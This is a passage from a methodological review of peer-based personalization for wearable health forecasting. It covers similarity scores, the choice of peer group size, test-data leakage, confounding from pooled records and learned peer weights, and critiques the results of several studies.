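A person with wearable data has many records and therefore many embeddings. In *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users*, Yang, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) train a network on pooled data to predict the outcome. They then average each person's embeddings and compare the averages by cosine similarity. Averaging can hide variation, so someone whose mood is always middling may resemble someone whose mood swings between extremes. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) retrieves similar samples instead of similar users, so a person could be a good peer on some days and not others. Its embeddings come from unlabelled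 recordings, so they do not require stress ratings.

In *Modeling inter-individual differences in ambulatory-based multimodal signals via metric learning*, Paromita, Mundnich and colleagues (2023) used data from 139 healthcare workers to train a network on pairs of records from the same person. The network learns a transformation that reduces differences between people but keeps the differences related to stress, anxiety and mood. The researchers also grouped participants by stable traits, such as personality, and trained a separate model for each group.

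No similarity measure is best for all data. In *A Novel Patient Similarity Network (PSN) Framework Based on Multi-Model Deep Learning*, Euclidean distance worked better when the researchers coded each category as a separate yes-or-no feature, while cosine similarity worked better on embeddings of clinical text.

### Learning which features matter

Kim and Dubin estimate a weight for each feature from past patients' outcomes. Their score is

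Σ*w*ₚ*a*ₚ*b*ₚ / (√Σ*w*ₚ*a*ₚ² × √Σ*w*ₚ*b*ₚ²)

where *w*ₚ is the weight of feature *p*. If the third feature in their example has no bearing on the outcome and gets a weight of zero, the score between *A* and *C* rises to 1, while *A* and *B* stay at 0.894.

The weights come from a regression method called the relaxed adaptive group lasso. A lasso penalises large coefficients, which sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero. The group version keeps or drops a feature together with its transformations, such as its square, so a feature with a curved relationship to the outcome can still be kept. The adaptive version penalises a feature less if a first fit suggests it is important. Penalties also make the remaining coefficients too small, so the relaxed version refits them with a weaker penalty or none.

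Features that the lasso drops get a weight of zero. For the rest, Kim and Dubin tried both equal weights and weights proportional to the size of each feature's coefficients.

In *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration*, Krikella and Dubin (2025) computed similarity without using outcomes, reasoning that a new patient does not have one yet. Kim and Dubin's method avoids this problem because it needs only the outcomes of earlier patients.

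They tested it on simulated datasets of 10,000 records with 20 features. Ten of the features affected the outcome, and their effects were weak, moderate or strong. The event rate was 10% or 50%. When events were rare, they measured discrimination by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. An uninformative model would score about 0.1 here, the same as the event rate. They measured calibration error as the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities.

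The table compares ordinary cosine similarity with the version weighted by coefficient size. Both simulations have moderate effects.

| Data | Records kept | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10% events | 60% | 0.633 → 0.776 (precision-recall area) | 0.029 → 0.057 | 0.064 → 0.059 |
| Simulation, 50% events | 10% | 0.879 → 0.942 (AUROC) | 0.100 → 0.084 | 0.150 → 0.087 |
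| Intensive care, 11% deaths | 20% | 0.456 → 0.465 (precision-recall area) | 0.0195 → 0.0196 | 0.0724 → 0.0716 |

When events were rare, the weighted score separated cases from non-cases much better, but its calibration error nearly doubled. The Brier score still improved slightly. A doctor who only has to rank patients by risk might accept that trade-off, but one who has to tell a family the chance of survival might not. When the event rate was 50%, both discrimination and calibration improved.

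Dropping irrelevant features seems important, but it is not enough. In the rare-event simulation, giving all the selected features equal weight raised the area under the precision-recall curve only to 0.646. Weights from an ordinary regression, which keeps all 20 features, lowered it to 0.615. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.676 without using outcomes, but its calibration error was 0.054.

The simulations are weak evidence about differences between people, because every record in a dataset follows the same equation. The equation includes a squared term and an exponential, but the fitted regressions use only straight-line effects. A regression fitted to similar records can approximate a short stretch of a curve that a single line fitted to all the records would miss. Some of the gain may come from approximating curves, which a more flexible population model could also do. Kim and Dubin report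 that their method outperformed a random forest, a flexible model, trained on all the data. They have not yet tried fitting random forests to the similar subgroups.

The real data came from first intensive-care stays of at least 24 hours in a database of American hospitals. The 12 features were age, gender, a severity score and nine numbers summarising how heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation changed over the first day. Weighting the cosine similarity raised the area under the precision-recall curve by less than 0.01. The 95% interval was 0.360 to 0.560 with the ordinary version and 0.363 to 0.563 with the weighted one. A gain this small would matter little in practice, although overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference when both methods are tested on the same patients. One likely reason for the small gain is that the researchers had already chosen 12 relevant features,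 including a score designed to predict death, so there was little to discard.

### How many peers to keep

A small group of peers resembles the target person more closely, but a model fitted to it is less stable. Lee and colleagues had 15,649 admissions available for training. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.810 when trained on all of them and 0.830 when trained on the 6,000 most similar. They could not use fewer than 5,000, because some categories would have had no examples.

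They also used the death rate among the most similar patients as the prediction, which gave an AUROC of 0.759 with ten patients, 0.797 with 100 and 0.779 with 500. All three were lower than the AUROC of the regression fitted to everyone, so modelling the features helped more than finding close matches.

The best number of peers can differ for discrimination and calibration. In Krikella and Dubin's 2025 simulations, discrimination was best with a small group and calibration was best with everyone. They therefore chose the share of patients by minimising a weighted sum of errors in both. Small changes in the weights could change the best share greatly. For intensive-care patients with circulatory disease, it rose from 20.5% to 53.4% when the weight on calibration rose from 0.50 to 0.51, and it reached 87.1% at a weight of 0.55.

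The same study compared three ways of weighting patients within the chosen group, including one that deliberately gave the least similar patients the most weight. Performance barely differed between them. In those simulations, at least, the size of the group mattered far more than how the patients in it were weighted.

In *A general mixture loss function to optimize a personalized predictive model*, Krikella and Dubin (2026) ran 12 further simulated scenarios. They recommend searching 20% to 50% of the records, or up to 70% if calibration matters more. Their simulated patients belonged to two groups whose features affected the outcome differently, which is the situation similarity methods are meant for. The groups also had different typical values for those features, so a score based on the features had a good chance of separating them.

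In a dataset of 23,928 real patients with circulatory disease, the highest area under the precision-recall curve was 0.481, using the most similar 49% of people, compared with 0.478 using everyone. Each figure had a standard error of 0.060, so the study provides no evidence that selecting similar people improved discrimination in this dataset.

Other teams set the number by judgement. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, which describes a tool for patients considering spine surgery, uses the 50 most similar cases. A fixed number or share always produces a group, even for someone from a small population who has no close match. A minimum similarity score would reveal the shortage, but could leave that person with no peers.

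### When the score is wrong

A short history makes the score unreliable. Suppose the woman's true resting heart rate is 60 bpm, and two candidates with long records average 61 and 64. Her readings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 bpm. After four independent days, there is a 20% chance that her mean is above 62.5, which would make the candidate who averages 64 look closer. After 36 days, the chance is below 1%.

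The damage is greater when the app chooses peers by the same quantity it wants to estimate. If a feverish week pushes her mean up to 66 bpm, the closest candidates will be people whose usual heart rate is around 66. Their average matches her inflated one, so adding their records makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it. Matching by age or sex would be safer because a fever changes neither.

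Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed similarity score may be inaccurate when data are scarce or noisy, and they adjust each person's influence during training. In a glucose dataset with about ten days of data per person, the adjustments kept fluctuating.

A person's group can also change between measurements. *Graph-based analysis of inflammatory profiles in New Onset Refractory Status Epilepticus (NORSE)* (2026) studied patients with a rare condition in which prolonged seizures begin without an obvious cause. Between two samples, 14 of 24 patients moved to a different inflammatory group. The changes could reflect measurement noise or the course of the disease. Either way, peers chosen from the first sample might be a poor match by the second.

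*How can methods for classifying and clustering trajectories be used* (2025) applied several grouping methods to data from an Alzheimer's prevention trial and found limited overlap between the groups they produced. Which patients count as similar to a given person may therefore depend as much on the method as on the person.

Even perfectly measured averages can hide differences between people. Two people may average seven hours of sleep and have the same average mood, although late exercise improves one person's sleep and worsens the other's. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes a small study in which Rim, Xu and colleagues grouped pregnant women by how the link between activity and sleep changed over the pregnancy, instead of by average activity or sleep. The review warns that conclusions about any one woman should allow for uncertainty in the grouping.

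That uncertainty is large when histories are short. With 13 pairs of days, an estimated correlation has a standard error of almost 0.3 when the true correlation is zero, so two people with no link between exercise and sleep could easily appear to respond in opposite ways. Matching people on their responses requires information that the target person lacks.

It is also unclear how much it helps to use outcome information when forming groups. *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026), a review, found no studies comparing groups formed with and without outcome information. It adds that a model may predict adequately even if its groups do not correspond to real subgroups. Good forecasts therefore do not prove that the chosen peers resemble the target person in the way the analyst assumes.

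Missing data can create false matches. If two people take off their watches at night and the app fills in the average sleep of all users, the two will match exactly on sleep. Hammelrath and colleagues generally treated an empty location trace as time spent at home, so two people whose phones had stopped recording could both look housebound.

Leaving out incomplete records avoids matching people on invented values but leaves fewer people to compare. Lee and colleagues kept 17,152 of 29,149 admissions, partly because they considered hospital data abundant. An app with 40 users could be left with too few people if it did the same. Xu, Chikersal and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Collaborative-Filtering for Personalized Behavior Modeling*, instead fill gaps in students' phone and wearable data using weights based on how their behaviour relates to other students'. They tested the method on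 data with few gaps, so its accuracy with long gaps is uncertain. Krikella and Dubin suggest that the gaps themselves could be informative, since doctors may order the same tests for similar patients. In wearable data, however, a shared gap may only mean that two people charge their watches at the same time.

### Keeping test data out of the choice of peers

To test a forecast fairly, an analyst has to choose peers using only what the app would have known at the time. Suppose the analyst holds back 14 days of the woman's mood ratings for testing and has 40 candidate peers whose moods are unrelated to hers. Assuming independent days, the best-matching candidate will typically have a correlation of about 0.57 with her over those 14 days by chance. If the analyst uses the test ratings to pick that candidate, the model will appear to forecast her mood even though the match is a coincidence.

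Test data can also leak less obviously, through scaling limits, feature weights and embeddings. These all affect who counts as similar, so the analyst has to calculate them without the test records too. Yang and colleagues train on the first half of each person's history and test on the second. They specify the training data for the forecasting network, but say only that the network behind the similarity scores was trained on data pooled from all users. If that pool included the second half of each history, later outcomes could have influenced the choice of peers.

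In hospital data, the same patient can appear in both the training and test data. Lee and colleagues treated each admission as a separate patient, although patients in the database averaged 1.24 admissions. Two intensive-care admissions during one hospital stay would have the same outcome, and one could be among the other's closest matches. This would hardly affect a prediction based on 6,000 peers, but it could affect one based on ten.

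Kim and Dubin's final validation has a related weakness, as do both of Krikella and Dubin's studies. All three draw a random sample of patients with replacement, so that some appear more than once, and only then split it into 80% for training and 20% for testing. On average, about 55% of the test records have an exact copy in the training set. A copy has the highest possible similarity, so the group of peers always includes it, and its outcome is the correct one. This probably makes all the measures look somewhat better than they are, and it favours small groups, in which one copy has more influence. Splitting the patients first and resampling within each part would prevent this.

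## Training on peers' records with fixed and learned weights

After choosing the peers, an analyst can add their records directly to the target person's training data. The analyst can fix each record's weight in advance or learn the weights while fitting the model.

### A fixed weight on the person's own data

Subramanian and Rahmani used fixed weights in models for "what if" questions, such as how a student's heart rate would respond to a bad night's sleep. Their 20 students were part of a larger project at the University of California, Irvine. To find each student's three peers, the researchers computed a cosine similarity for each type of feature and took a weighted average of these scores. They gave the student's own records a higher weight than the peers' records, but the paper does not give its value.

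That value matters because the histories varied so much in length. *Physiological and emotional assessment of college students using wearable and mobile devices* (Labbaf, Abbasian and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's dataset, which covers 21 students for between 1.0 and 13.4 months each. Three peers with the average history of 7.8 months would supply about 710 days. If each of a student's own days had a weight of 3 and each peer day a weight of 1, a student with one month of data would have 11% of the total weight, and a student with 13.4 months would have 63%. For the one-month student's data to count for half, the weight would have to be about 23. With a fixed weight per record, the peers' share falls as the student's history grows, as the ideal weight does, but it doesn't depend on how different the peers are from the student.

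For each student, Subramanian and Rahmani modelled how 14 measurements changed from one day to the next, using the previous day's values as inputs. They first searched for links with a version of the PC (Peter-Clark) algorithm. It starts with every possible link from yesterday's values to today's changes, then tests each one using a weighted partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables are related after removing the linear effects of other variables. The algorithm keeps links with a p-value below 0.05 and removes the rest.

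With 14 measurements, there are 182 possible links between different variables. Even if none were real, about nine would pass a single round of tests by chance. Later rounds would remove some of them, but the paper describes no correction for the number of tests.

The remaining links determine the inputs for gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Every model also gets the previous value of the measurement it predicts. To make a "what if" forecast, the researchers take a recent day, alter a value such as the activity score, and use the trees to predict the change from that day to the next. They add random noise based on the model's past errors, then use the result as the starting point for the day after. Repeating this with different noise gives a range of possible outcomes.

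On held-out days, the mean absolute error was 4.71 bpm for average heart rate. On scales that run to 100, it was 6.88 points for the sleep score, 6.45 for readiness and 7.07 for activity. The paper calls this accuracy reasonable, while Subramanian and Rahmani's research group calls it strong on its website. Both descriptions are hard to judge without a comparison. The paper reports no run without the peers' records, so it doesn't show whether augmentation helped. It also doesn't compare the model with predicting each person's average, or with predicting that tomorrow will be the same as today.

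Some of the scores are easy to forecast because of how Oura calculates them. In the formula that Labbaf and colleagues reproduce, 75% of the activity score comes from components that cover the past seven days, so consecutive scores use much of the same data. The readiness score has separate components for the previous day and the previous night, so a link from yesterday's activity to today's readiness may come partly from the formula.

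Subramanian and Rahmani also report a plausibility score. They count a forecast day as plausible if the 5th to 95th percentile range of the simulated values stays within realistic physiological limits. The median score was 0.9643, or 27 out of 28. However, the simulation already clips each value to realistic limits before passing it to the next day. If both steps used the same limits, every forecast would pass, even one from a model that produced random numbers. The slightly lower score suggests that the limits or their handling differed somewhere, but the test would still be weak, because it could pass a resting heart rate forecast of 90 bpm for a woman who averages 60.

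The "what if" results are also difficult to interpret. The high-activity scenario raised the activity score by 14.8 points on average, and the low-sleep scenario lowered the sleep score by 16.0. If the scenarios set those scores directly, part of each shift is the intervention itself. The predicted shifts varied widely between students, which the researchers take as evidence that individuals respond differently, but some of the variation could come from differences in the peers each student's model borrowed from. The researchers plan to test the predictions against real interventions.

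### What the weights do inside the model

When fitting an average or a regression line, giving a record a weight of 3 has the same effect as entering it three times. In a hypothetical example, the woman with the smartwatch now has 60 days of data, and the app gives each day a weight of 3. It adds 60 days from each of three peers and gives each of those days a weight of 1. Her records and the peers' records then have a weight of 180 each, so hers make up half the total.

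The usual formula for the effective sample size of weighted records comes from the statistician Leslie Kish. As *balance* (2023), a description of a software package for survey weights, gives it, the formula is equivalent to

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of record *i*. Here the sum of the weights is 360 and the sum of their squares is 720, so the effective sample size is 360²/720 = 180.

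Tripling the sample size makes it much easier for a link to pass the test. A correlation has to reach about 0.25 to have a p-value below 0.05 with 60 days of data, but only about 0.15 with 180. A correlation of 0.15 has a p-value of 0.25 on her own days and 0.04 in the augmented data, so the search would keep the link only with the augmented data. If the software incorrectly used the total weight of 360 as the number of records, the p-value would fall to 0.004.

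That link may exist only in the peers' records. If late exercise and next-day mood have a correlation of zero in her records and 0.30 in theirs, the correlation in the augmented data is 0.15, assuming everyone has the same averages and spreads. It is also 0.15 if the correlation is −0.10 for her and 0.40 for them. In that case the model would get the direction wrong for her and might recommend late exercise even though it lowers her mood.

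Real links can disappear in the same way. A correlation of 0.30 in her data and −0.30 in her peers' would average to zero. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* warns that pooling measurements from different laboratory experiments can create false links and hide real ones.

The effective sample size of 180 describes how precisely the records estimate the correlation in the mixture, not how many days of information the app has about her. Kish's formula also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Because the weights depend on whose records they are, this assumption fails if her outcomes differ from her peers'. The formula also assumes that the days are independent. If both series have a serial correlation of 0.5, the 180 days are equivalent to about 108 independent days for testing a correlation, and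 the p-value rises to 0.12.

Her 60 days of data are too few to establish whether the link holds for her. The standard error of a correlation over that period is about 0.13, and she would need roughly 350 independent days for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15. The analyst can at least check whether her records clearly contradict the link. The analyst can also refit the model, leaving out one peer at a time, to see whether the link depends on one person.

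Peers can influence some parts of a model much more than others. A decision tree divides the records into groups and, in its simplest form, predicts the weighted average of each group. Suppose the woman walked more than 15,000 steps on two of her 60 days, and her peers did so on 30 of their 180. If each of her days counts as much as three peer days, she and her peers have equal weight overall, but her share of a group containing only those high-step days is 6/36, or 17%. If she has never walked that far, her share is zero. "What if" questions are often about unusual days, so the answers can depend far more on the peers than their overall weight of one half suggests.

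### Links created by differences between people

A pooled dataset can show a correlation that exists in no individual's records. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) illustrates this with river data. The altitude of a river's catchment is constant, so it can't make two measurements rise and fall together within that catchment. But altitude differs between catchments, so it can create a correlation between the two measurements when researchers pool the data.

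Stable traits have the same effect in health data. Suppose the woman's peers walk more than she does and report better moods, each by one standard deviation of day-to-day variation. Even if steps and mood are unrelated within every person, their correlation in the constructed dataset is 0.20. With an effective sample size of 180, the p-value is 0.007.

Modelling changes instead of levels, as Subramanian and Rahmani do, removes part of this problem because everyone's average change over several months is close to zero. But peers' records can still introduce false links. Suppose her resting heart rate averages 60 bpm and her peers' averages 72, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 6. After a reading of 66, her heart rate will probably fall the next day because 66 is high for her, while a peer's will probably rise because 66 is low for them.

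If the records aren't labelled by person, a model can use other measurements as clues to whose they are. If the peers usually walk more, a high step count suggests that the record is a peer's and therefore predicts a rise in heart rate. Suppose the peers' step counts are also two standard deviations higher than hers, and heart rate has a serial correlation of 0.5. The partial correlation between yesterday's steps and today's change in heart rate, controlling for yesterday's heart rate, is then 0.22. The search would keep this link, and the model would predict that walking raises her resting heart rate, even though walking doesn't affect anyone's heart rate in this example.

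As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose adding a variable that labels each dataset, which here would mean each person. Their algorithm can account for this label when it tests a link, which removes confounding by traits that stay constant over time, even if nobody has measured them. They also label time points, which can correct for an event that affects everyone at once, such as the students' lockdown. Neither label can correct for a hidden cause that varies over time within one person, such as a period of illness.

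A simpler approach is to subtract each person's average from their values. *Manipulation of Intensive Longitudinal Data*, a tutorial for psychologists, treats splitting each variable into within-person and between-person parts as required. The study protocol *Correlates between spirituality, self-regulation and mental health in youths from the community* also calls for subtracting each person's average, so that links between variables reflect changes within people.

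Subtracting averages does not help if the peers respond differently from the target person. In the earlier example, the woman's correlation was zero and her peers' was 0.30, and centring the data would change neither. *Data integration in causal inference* describes other methods, which analyse each dataset separately and then combine the results. Applied to people, these methods would show that the evidence came from the peers, but the test on the woman's records would again use only 60 days of data.

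### Scaling the combined records

Before training the trees, Subramanian and Rahmani standardized each value using the mean and standard deviation of the augmented data. A value of zero therefore represents the average of that data, not the student's own average.

The difference matters when the model makes repeated forecasts. In another constructed example, the woman's resting heart rate averages 60 bpm and her peers' averages 66. Both have a day-to-day standard deviation of 6 bpm and a serial correlation of 0.5, and her data and her peers' data each get half the weight. A regression that predicts tomorrow's change from today's heart rate will forecast a return to 63, the average of the mixture. If she starts at her usual 60, the forecast rises by 1.2 bpm on the first day and reaches 62.9 after a week, almost halfway to her peers' average, even though nothing about her has changed.

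The drift comes from using one average for several people, and subtracting each person's own average first would prevent it. Changing the units does not cause it, because the same regression on raw values would drift just as far. The drift could also distort the "what if" results. Subramanian and Rahmani measure an intervention's effect as the difference between the final forecast and a baseline value. If the baseline is the starting value, movement towards the peers counts as part of the effect. A second forecast from the same day without the intervention would be a better comparison.

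A new user has no personal average to subtract. Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, tested how much this matters when a wrist sensor detects stress from the skin's electrical conductance, which varies with sweat. They first trained a neural network on recordings from 43 people in which experts had marked faulty signals. They then trained it to recognise stress and amusement in a separate dataset of 15 people, holding out one person at a time, and compared it with an identical network that had not been trained on the first recordings.

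The earlier training raised the F1 score, averaged over the categories, by 0.078 to 0.227 when the held-out person's signal was scaled using only other people's data. The gain was only 0.020 to 0.050, and no longer statistically significant, when the scale was set using that person's whole recording. One explanation is that the earlier training made the network less sensitive to differences in signal strength between people, which personal scaling already removes.

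The result did not hold in a second dataset of 26 people, where personal scaling increased the gain from the earlier training. Researchers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to compare studies that scaled their data differently. They often can't tell which data a study used to set the scale, either. Chai and colleagues found this information in only five of 50 published studies that used the 15-person dataset. If researchers set the scale using the whole recording, their forecasts relied on later data that a real device would not have had.

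Personal scaling can also make a model less accurate. *A Neuro-Symbolic System for Interpretable Multimodal Physiological Signals Integration* (2026) describes a system that detects fatigue from eye movements and blood flow in the front of the brain. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the researchers scaled each person's data relative to that person's alert state, and 80.3% when they used the same scale for everyone. Subtracting a personal baseline removes the person's absolute level, which may carry useful information. The researchers still favoured personal scaling because they expected it to work better for people who differ from the original group.

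### Joining one person's days to another's

A model of day-to-day changes needs pairs of consecutive days from the same person. If a program places the peers' records below the woman's and calculates all the differences, it will subtract her last reading from a peer's first. If her average is 60 bpm and the peer's is 66, this typically adds a false overnight rise of 6 bpm.

Three such errors among 239 differences would usually do little harm. But with 40 people who each have 14 days of data, 39 of the 559 differences (7%) would cross from one person to another. Sorting the combined table by date instead of by person could make nearly every difference a comparison between two people. Subramanian and Rahmani do not describe how they handled the joins between people's records.

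*Modeling qualitative between-person heterogeneity in time series* explains that a model using the previous time point must exclude the first time point in each series and any that follows a missing value. For 40 people with 14 complete days each, this leaves 520 pairs of consecutive days from 560 days of data.

When people answer several times a day, the night also interrupts the series. The tutorial in *Manipulation of Intensive Longitudinal Data* therefore takes each previous value from the same participant and the same day. The youth study in *Correlates between spirituality, self-regulation and mental health in youths from the community* will follow the same rule, because the overnight gap is much longer than the gaps between daytime questions. It asks four sets of questions a day for ten days, so a participant who answers all of them supplies 30 usable pairs of consecutive answers instead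 of 39. The study will also exclude pairs that span the gap between its two waves.

Missing values can produce false changes in the data. In the dataset that Labbaf and colleagues describe, a zero in Oura's activity or readiness score means the score is missing. A program that treats the zero as a real score would record a fall from 80 to 0 and a full recovery the next day. Subramanian and Rahmani filled gaps with medians, which avoids such extremes but still produces false changes, because the value jumps to the median when a gap starts, stays there, and jumps away when the gap ends. This could matter most for the smartwatch, which had an average participation rate of 51%, compared with 85% for the ring.

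Dates can cause similar trouble. The ring's sleep file labels each night's sleep with the day before it ended, so sleep from Monday night to Tuesday morning is labeled Monday. An analyst who assumes Monday's sleep came before Monday's exercise would get the order wrong.

### Learning the weights during training

Yang and colleagues train a separate neural network for each target person and adjust everyone else's influence during training, to avoid choosing a weight for each person in advance. The network has an encoder, which turns a record into an embedding, and a prediction head, which turns the embedding into a forecast.

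Training minimises the sum of three parts:

λₚ × *L*(own records)

\+ λₛ × Σ αⱼ*s*ⱼ*L*(records of similar person *j*)

\+ λ_d × Σ αⱼ(1 − *s*ⱼ)*R*(records of dissimilar person *j*)

*L* is the forecast error, and *s*ⱼ is the fixed similarity score, from 0 to 1, between person *j* and the target person. The learned weights, αⱼ, add up to 1 across everyone except the target person. The three λ values set the balance between the parts.

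The first part of the training objective fits the network to the target person's own records. The second part trains it to predict similar people's outcomes too, giving more influence to those with a high similarity score and a high learned weight.

The last part uses dissimilar people as a contrast. It passes a dissimilar person's record through that person's own encoder and the target person's encoder. If the two embeddings are closer than a set margin, *R* adds a penalty that pushes the target person's encoder away from the other one. This part uses the dissimilar people's inputs but not their outcomes. Yang and colleagues argue that the contrast helps the network avoid misleading patterns. But the penalty does not guarantee different forecasts, because the prediction head can compensate for a change in the embeddings.

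The learned weights add up to 1, so they mostly determine how the influence of the peers' records is divided, while the λ values have more effect on its total amount.

Training alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, the method updates the network using batches of records from the target person and the others. It then holds the network fixed and calculates a cost for each other person:

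*c*ⱼ = λₛ*s*ⱼ*L* − λ_d(1 − *s*ⱼ)*R*

The paper turns the costs into weights with the formula

αⱼ = exp(*c*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*c*ₖ)

The printed formula gives higher weights to people with higher costs, but the accompanying text describes the opposite. For two people with costs of 1 and 2, the formula gives weights of 27% and 73%. A minus sign before each cost would swap these weights and match the text.

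That correction creates another inconsistency. According to the text, a low cost can indicate a dissimilar person whose embeddings are far from the target person's. But *R* is small for such a person, so the formula subtracts less and the cost is higher. With the minus sign, the method would favour similar people whose outcomes the network predicts well, as intended, but also dissimilar people whose embeddings overlap with the target person's. The paper alone does not show which version of the formula produced the results.

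The exponential also makes the weights sensitive to the units of the error. If two errors differ by 1, one weight is 2.7 times the other, and if they differ by 10, it is about 22,000 times the other. For outcomes with large values, such as glucose responses, nearly all the weight could go to one person unless the analyst rescales the errors first.

Judging peers by this prediction error is also a problem because it measures how well the network predicts a peer's outcomes, not whether the peer's data improve forecasts for the target person. Someone who gives the same loneliness rating every day is easy to predict and could get a high weight under the rule in the text, while teaching the network almost nothing about what makes the target person lonely. A more direct test would check how each peer's data affect predictions on held-out records from the target person, though a short history may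 leave few records for this.

### Results with learned weights

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. In the first, participants rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 up to five times a day. The second has daily ratings of positive and negative affect from the same student project that Subramanian and Rahmani used, so the two papers are not entirely independent evidence. The third records the rise in glucose after meals for 45 adults, each followed for about ten days. The fourth, Globem, contains phone and Fitbit data, from which the method predicts the next day's sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that a person spends asleep.

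They ran every task with a simple network and with a transformer, a more complex type that uses attention. The table shows the root mean squared error (lower is better) for four of the seven approaches they compared. "Fixed weights" means that similarity scores set each person's influence throughout training, and "everyone merged" means adding all the other participants' records without distinction.

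| Outcome | Network | Learned weights | Fixed weights | Personal-only | Everyone merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Simple | 13.85 | 16.85 | 18.81 | 21.75 |
| Loneliness | Transformer | 15.13 | 19.60 | 22.70 | 25.60 |
| Positive affect | Simple | 15.56 | 17.85 | 17.16 | 22.47 |
| Positive affect | Transformer | 23.10 | 14.40 | 22.94 | 19.41 |
| Negative affect | Simple | 15.45 | 17.70 | 17.16 | 19.59 |
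| Negative affect | Transformer | 26.25 | 20.80 | 16.41 | 18.22 |
| Glucose response | Simple | 5,825 | 2,905 | 3,825 | 2,538 |
| Glucose response | Transformer | 2,524 | 2,795 | 5,011 | 2,486 |
| Sleep efficiency | Simple | 0.340 | 0.372 | 0.451 | 0.387 |
| Sleep efficiency | Transformer | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0.426 | 0.376 |

The method did best on loneliness. With the simple network, its error was 18% lower than that of fixed weights and 26% lower than that of a personal-only model. It also had the lowest error on sleep efficiency with both networks. When classifying loneliness or affect as high or low, it was always the most accurate, though sometimes only by a small margin. For loneliness with the simple network, its accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 79.9% for fixed weights.

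Learned weights gave the best result in 12 of 16 comparisons but the worst of all seven approaches in three, two of them the transformer's forecasts of positive and negative affect. For positive affect, fine-tuning a population transformer gave an error of 13.60, compared with 23.10 for the transformer with learned weights, and also did better than the simple network with learned weights. The choice of network therefore mattered as much as the choice of weights, and the paper's summary of "consistent improvements" is too strong.

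The worst remaining result was for glucose with the simple network. Its error of 5,825 was more than twice the 2,538 from merging everyone's records, and the personal-only model also did better. Holding back half of each history for testing left about five days of meals per person for training. Borrowing ought to help most when personal data is this scarce, and merging everyone's records did help. The transformer with learned weights had a much lower error, 2,524, but its error was slightly lower still when everyone's records were merged.

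The researchers suggest that unstable weights could at least serve as a warning of too little data. An app might then switch to a population model, but the researchers did not test such a rule or specify how much fluctuation should trigger it.

The results table also gives no standard errors, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences could be due to chance. It lists the same personal-only error, 17.16, for positive and negative affect with the simple network, which may be a copying mistake. It has no baseline that predicts each person's mean rating. The population model's error on loneliness was 33.20 with the simple network. If the ratings were spread evenly over the 100-point scale, guessing 50 every time would give an error of about 29, so beating the population model is weak evidence of accuracy.

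Yang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time from the simple network, a procedure known as ablation.

| Outcome | Full method | Without dissimilar people | Without similar people | Without learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 13.85 | 20.31 | 19.05 | 16.92 |
| Positive affect | 15.56 | 19.70 | 22.46 | 15.99 |
| Negative affect | 15.45 | 17.43 | 23.11 | 16.65 |
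| Glucose response | 5,825 | 5,217 | 5,901 | 5,107 |
| Sleep efficiency | 0.340 | 0.383 | 0.391 | 0.343 |

Compared with fixed weights, learned weights reduced the error by 18% for loneliness, but by only 7% for negative affect, 3% for positive affect and 1% for sleep efficiency. For glucose, they increased the error by 14%. Even with fixed weights, the glucose error was 5,107, about twice the error from merging everyone's data, so learning the weights accounts for only part of the poor glucose result.

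Removing the dissimilar people had a larger effect. The method then did worse than a personal-only model on loneliness and both kinds of affect, even though it still borrowed from similar people. This supports the idea that the contrast is useful. But if the researchers chose the λ values for the full method and did not adjust them after removing a part, the ablations would exaggerate how much that part matters. They also did not run ablations on the transformer, so the reason it did so badly on affect is unclear.

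Another test used only the most similar and most dissimilar people. At the 20% setting, for example, the network used the top 10% and the bottom 10% by similarity. Models trained on these smaller groups often did better than models trained on everyone.

Yang and colleagues published a chart of the final weights for each pair of participants. This raises a privacy concern because the chart shows whose data shaped whose model. They suggest that researchers who want to improve one person's model should collect more data from the people with high weights in it, but a high weight may only mean that a person is easy to predict. Even people with weights near zero influence the model, because the method trains the encoder on all participants' training records before any personal training begins.

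## What direct comparisons show about the benefit

To find out whether borrowing data helps, researchers need to forecast outcomes for the same people using different methods and score the forecasts on records from a later period. The four methods that matter here are a personal-only model, a model fitted to similar peers' records, a population model and the person-mean baseline. Comparing the peer model with the population model shows whether selecting similar peers improves the forecasts enough to justify the effort.

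If a study picks test days at random, a model can train on the days just before and after each test day, but an app in real use has no data from the days after.

None of the studies below includes all four rivals, so we have to piece the answer together.

### Years of weekly ratings from 121 students

Gala, Sprigler and colleagues compared three of the four in *From Detection to Forecasting*, using data from Dartmouth College students. A weekly four-question phone survey scored symptoms of anxiety and depression from 0 to 12, and the researchers divided the scores into normal, mild, moderate and severe. They kept the 121 students with at least 160 records. Most of their models forecast the next week's category from the previous four weeks, using the survey score and five scores for behaviour that phones can sense, such as sleep and social time.

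In each round of testing, 32 students acted as new users and the other 89 supplied training data. For each new user, the researchers summarised the first 15 weeks by the average, variability and consistency of the five behaviour scores, then found the most similar training student. They fitted one set of models to that student's data alone and another to data from all 89. They trained the personal-only models on each student's own history as it built up.

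| Model | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, most similar student | Accuracy, all 89 students | Recall of severe weeks, most similar student | Recall of severe weeks, all 89 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | not tested | 0.579 | 0.777 | 0.007 | 0.322 |
| Linear regression | not tested | 0.591 | 0.772 | 0.004 | 0.344 |
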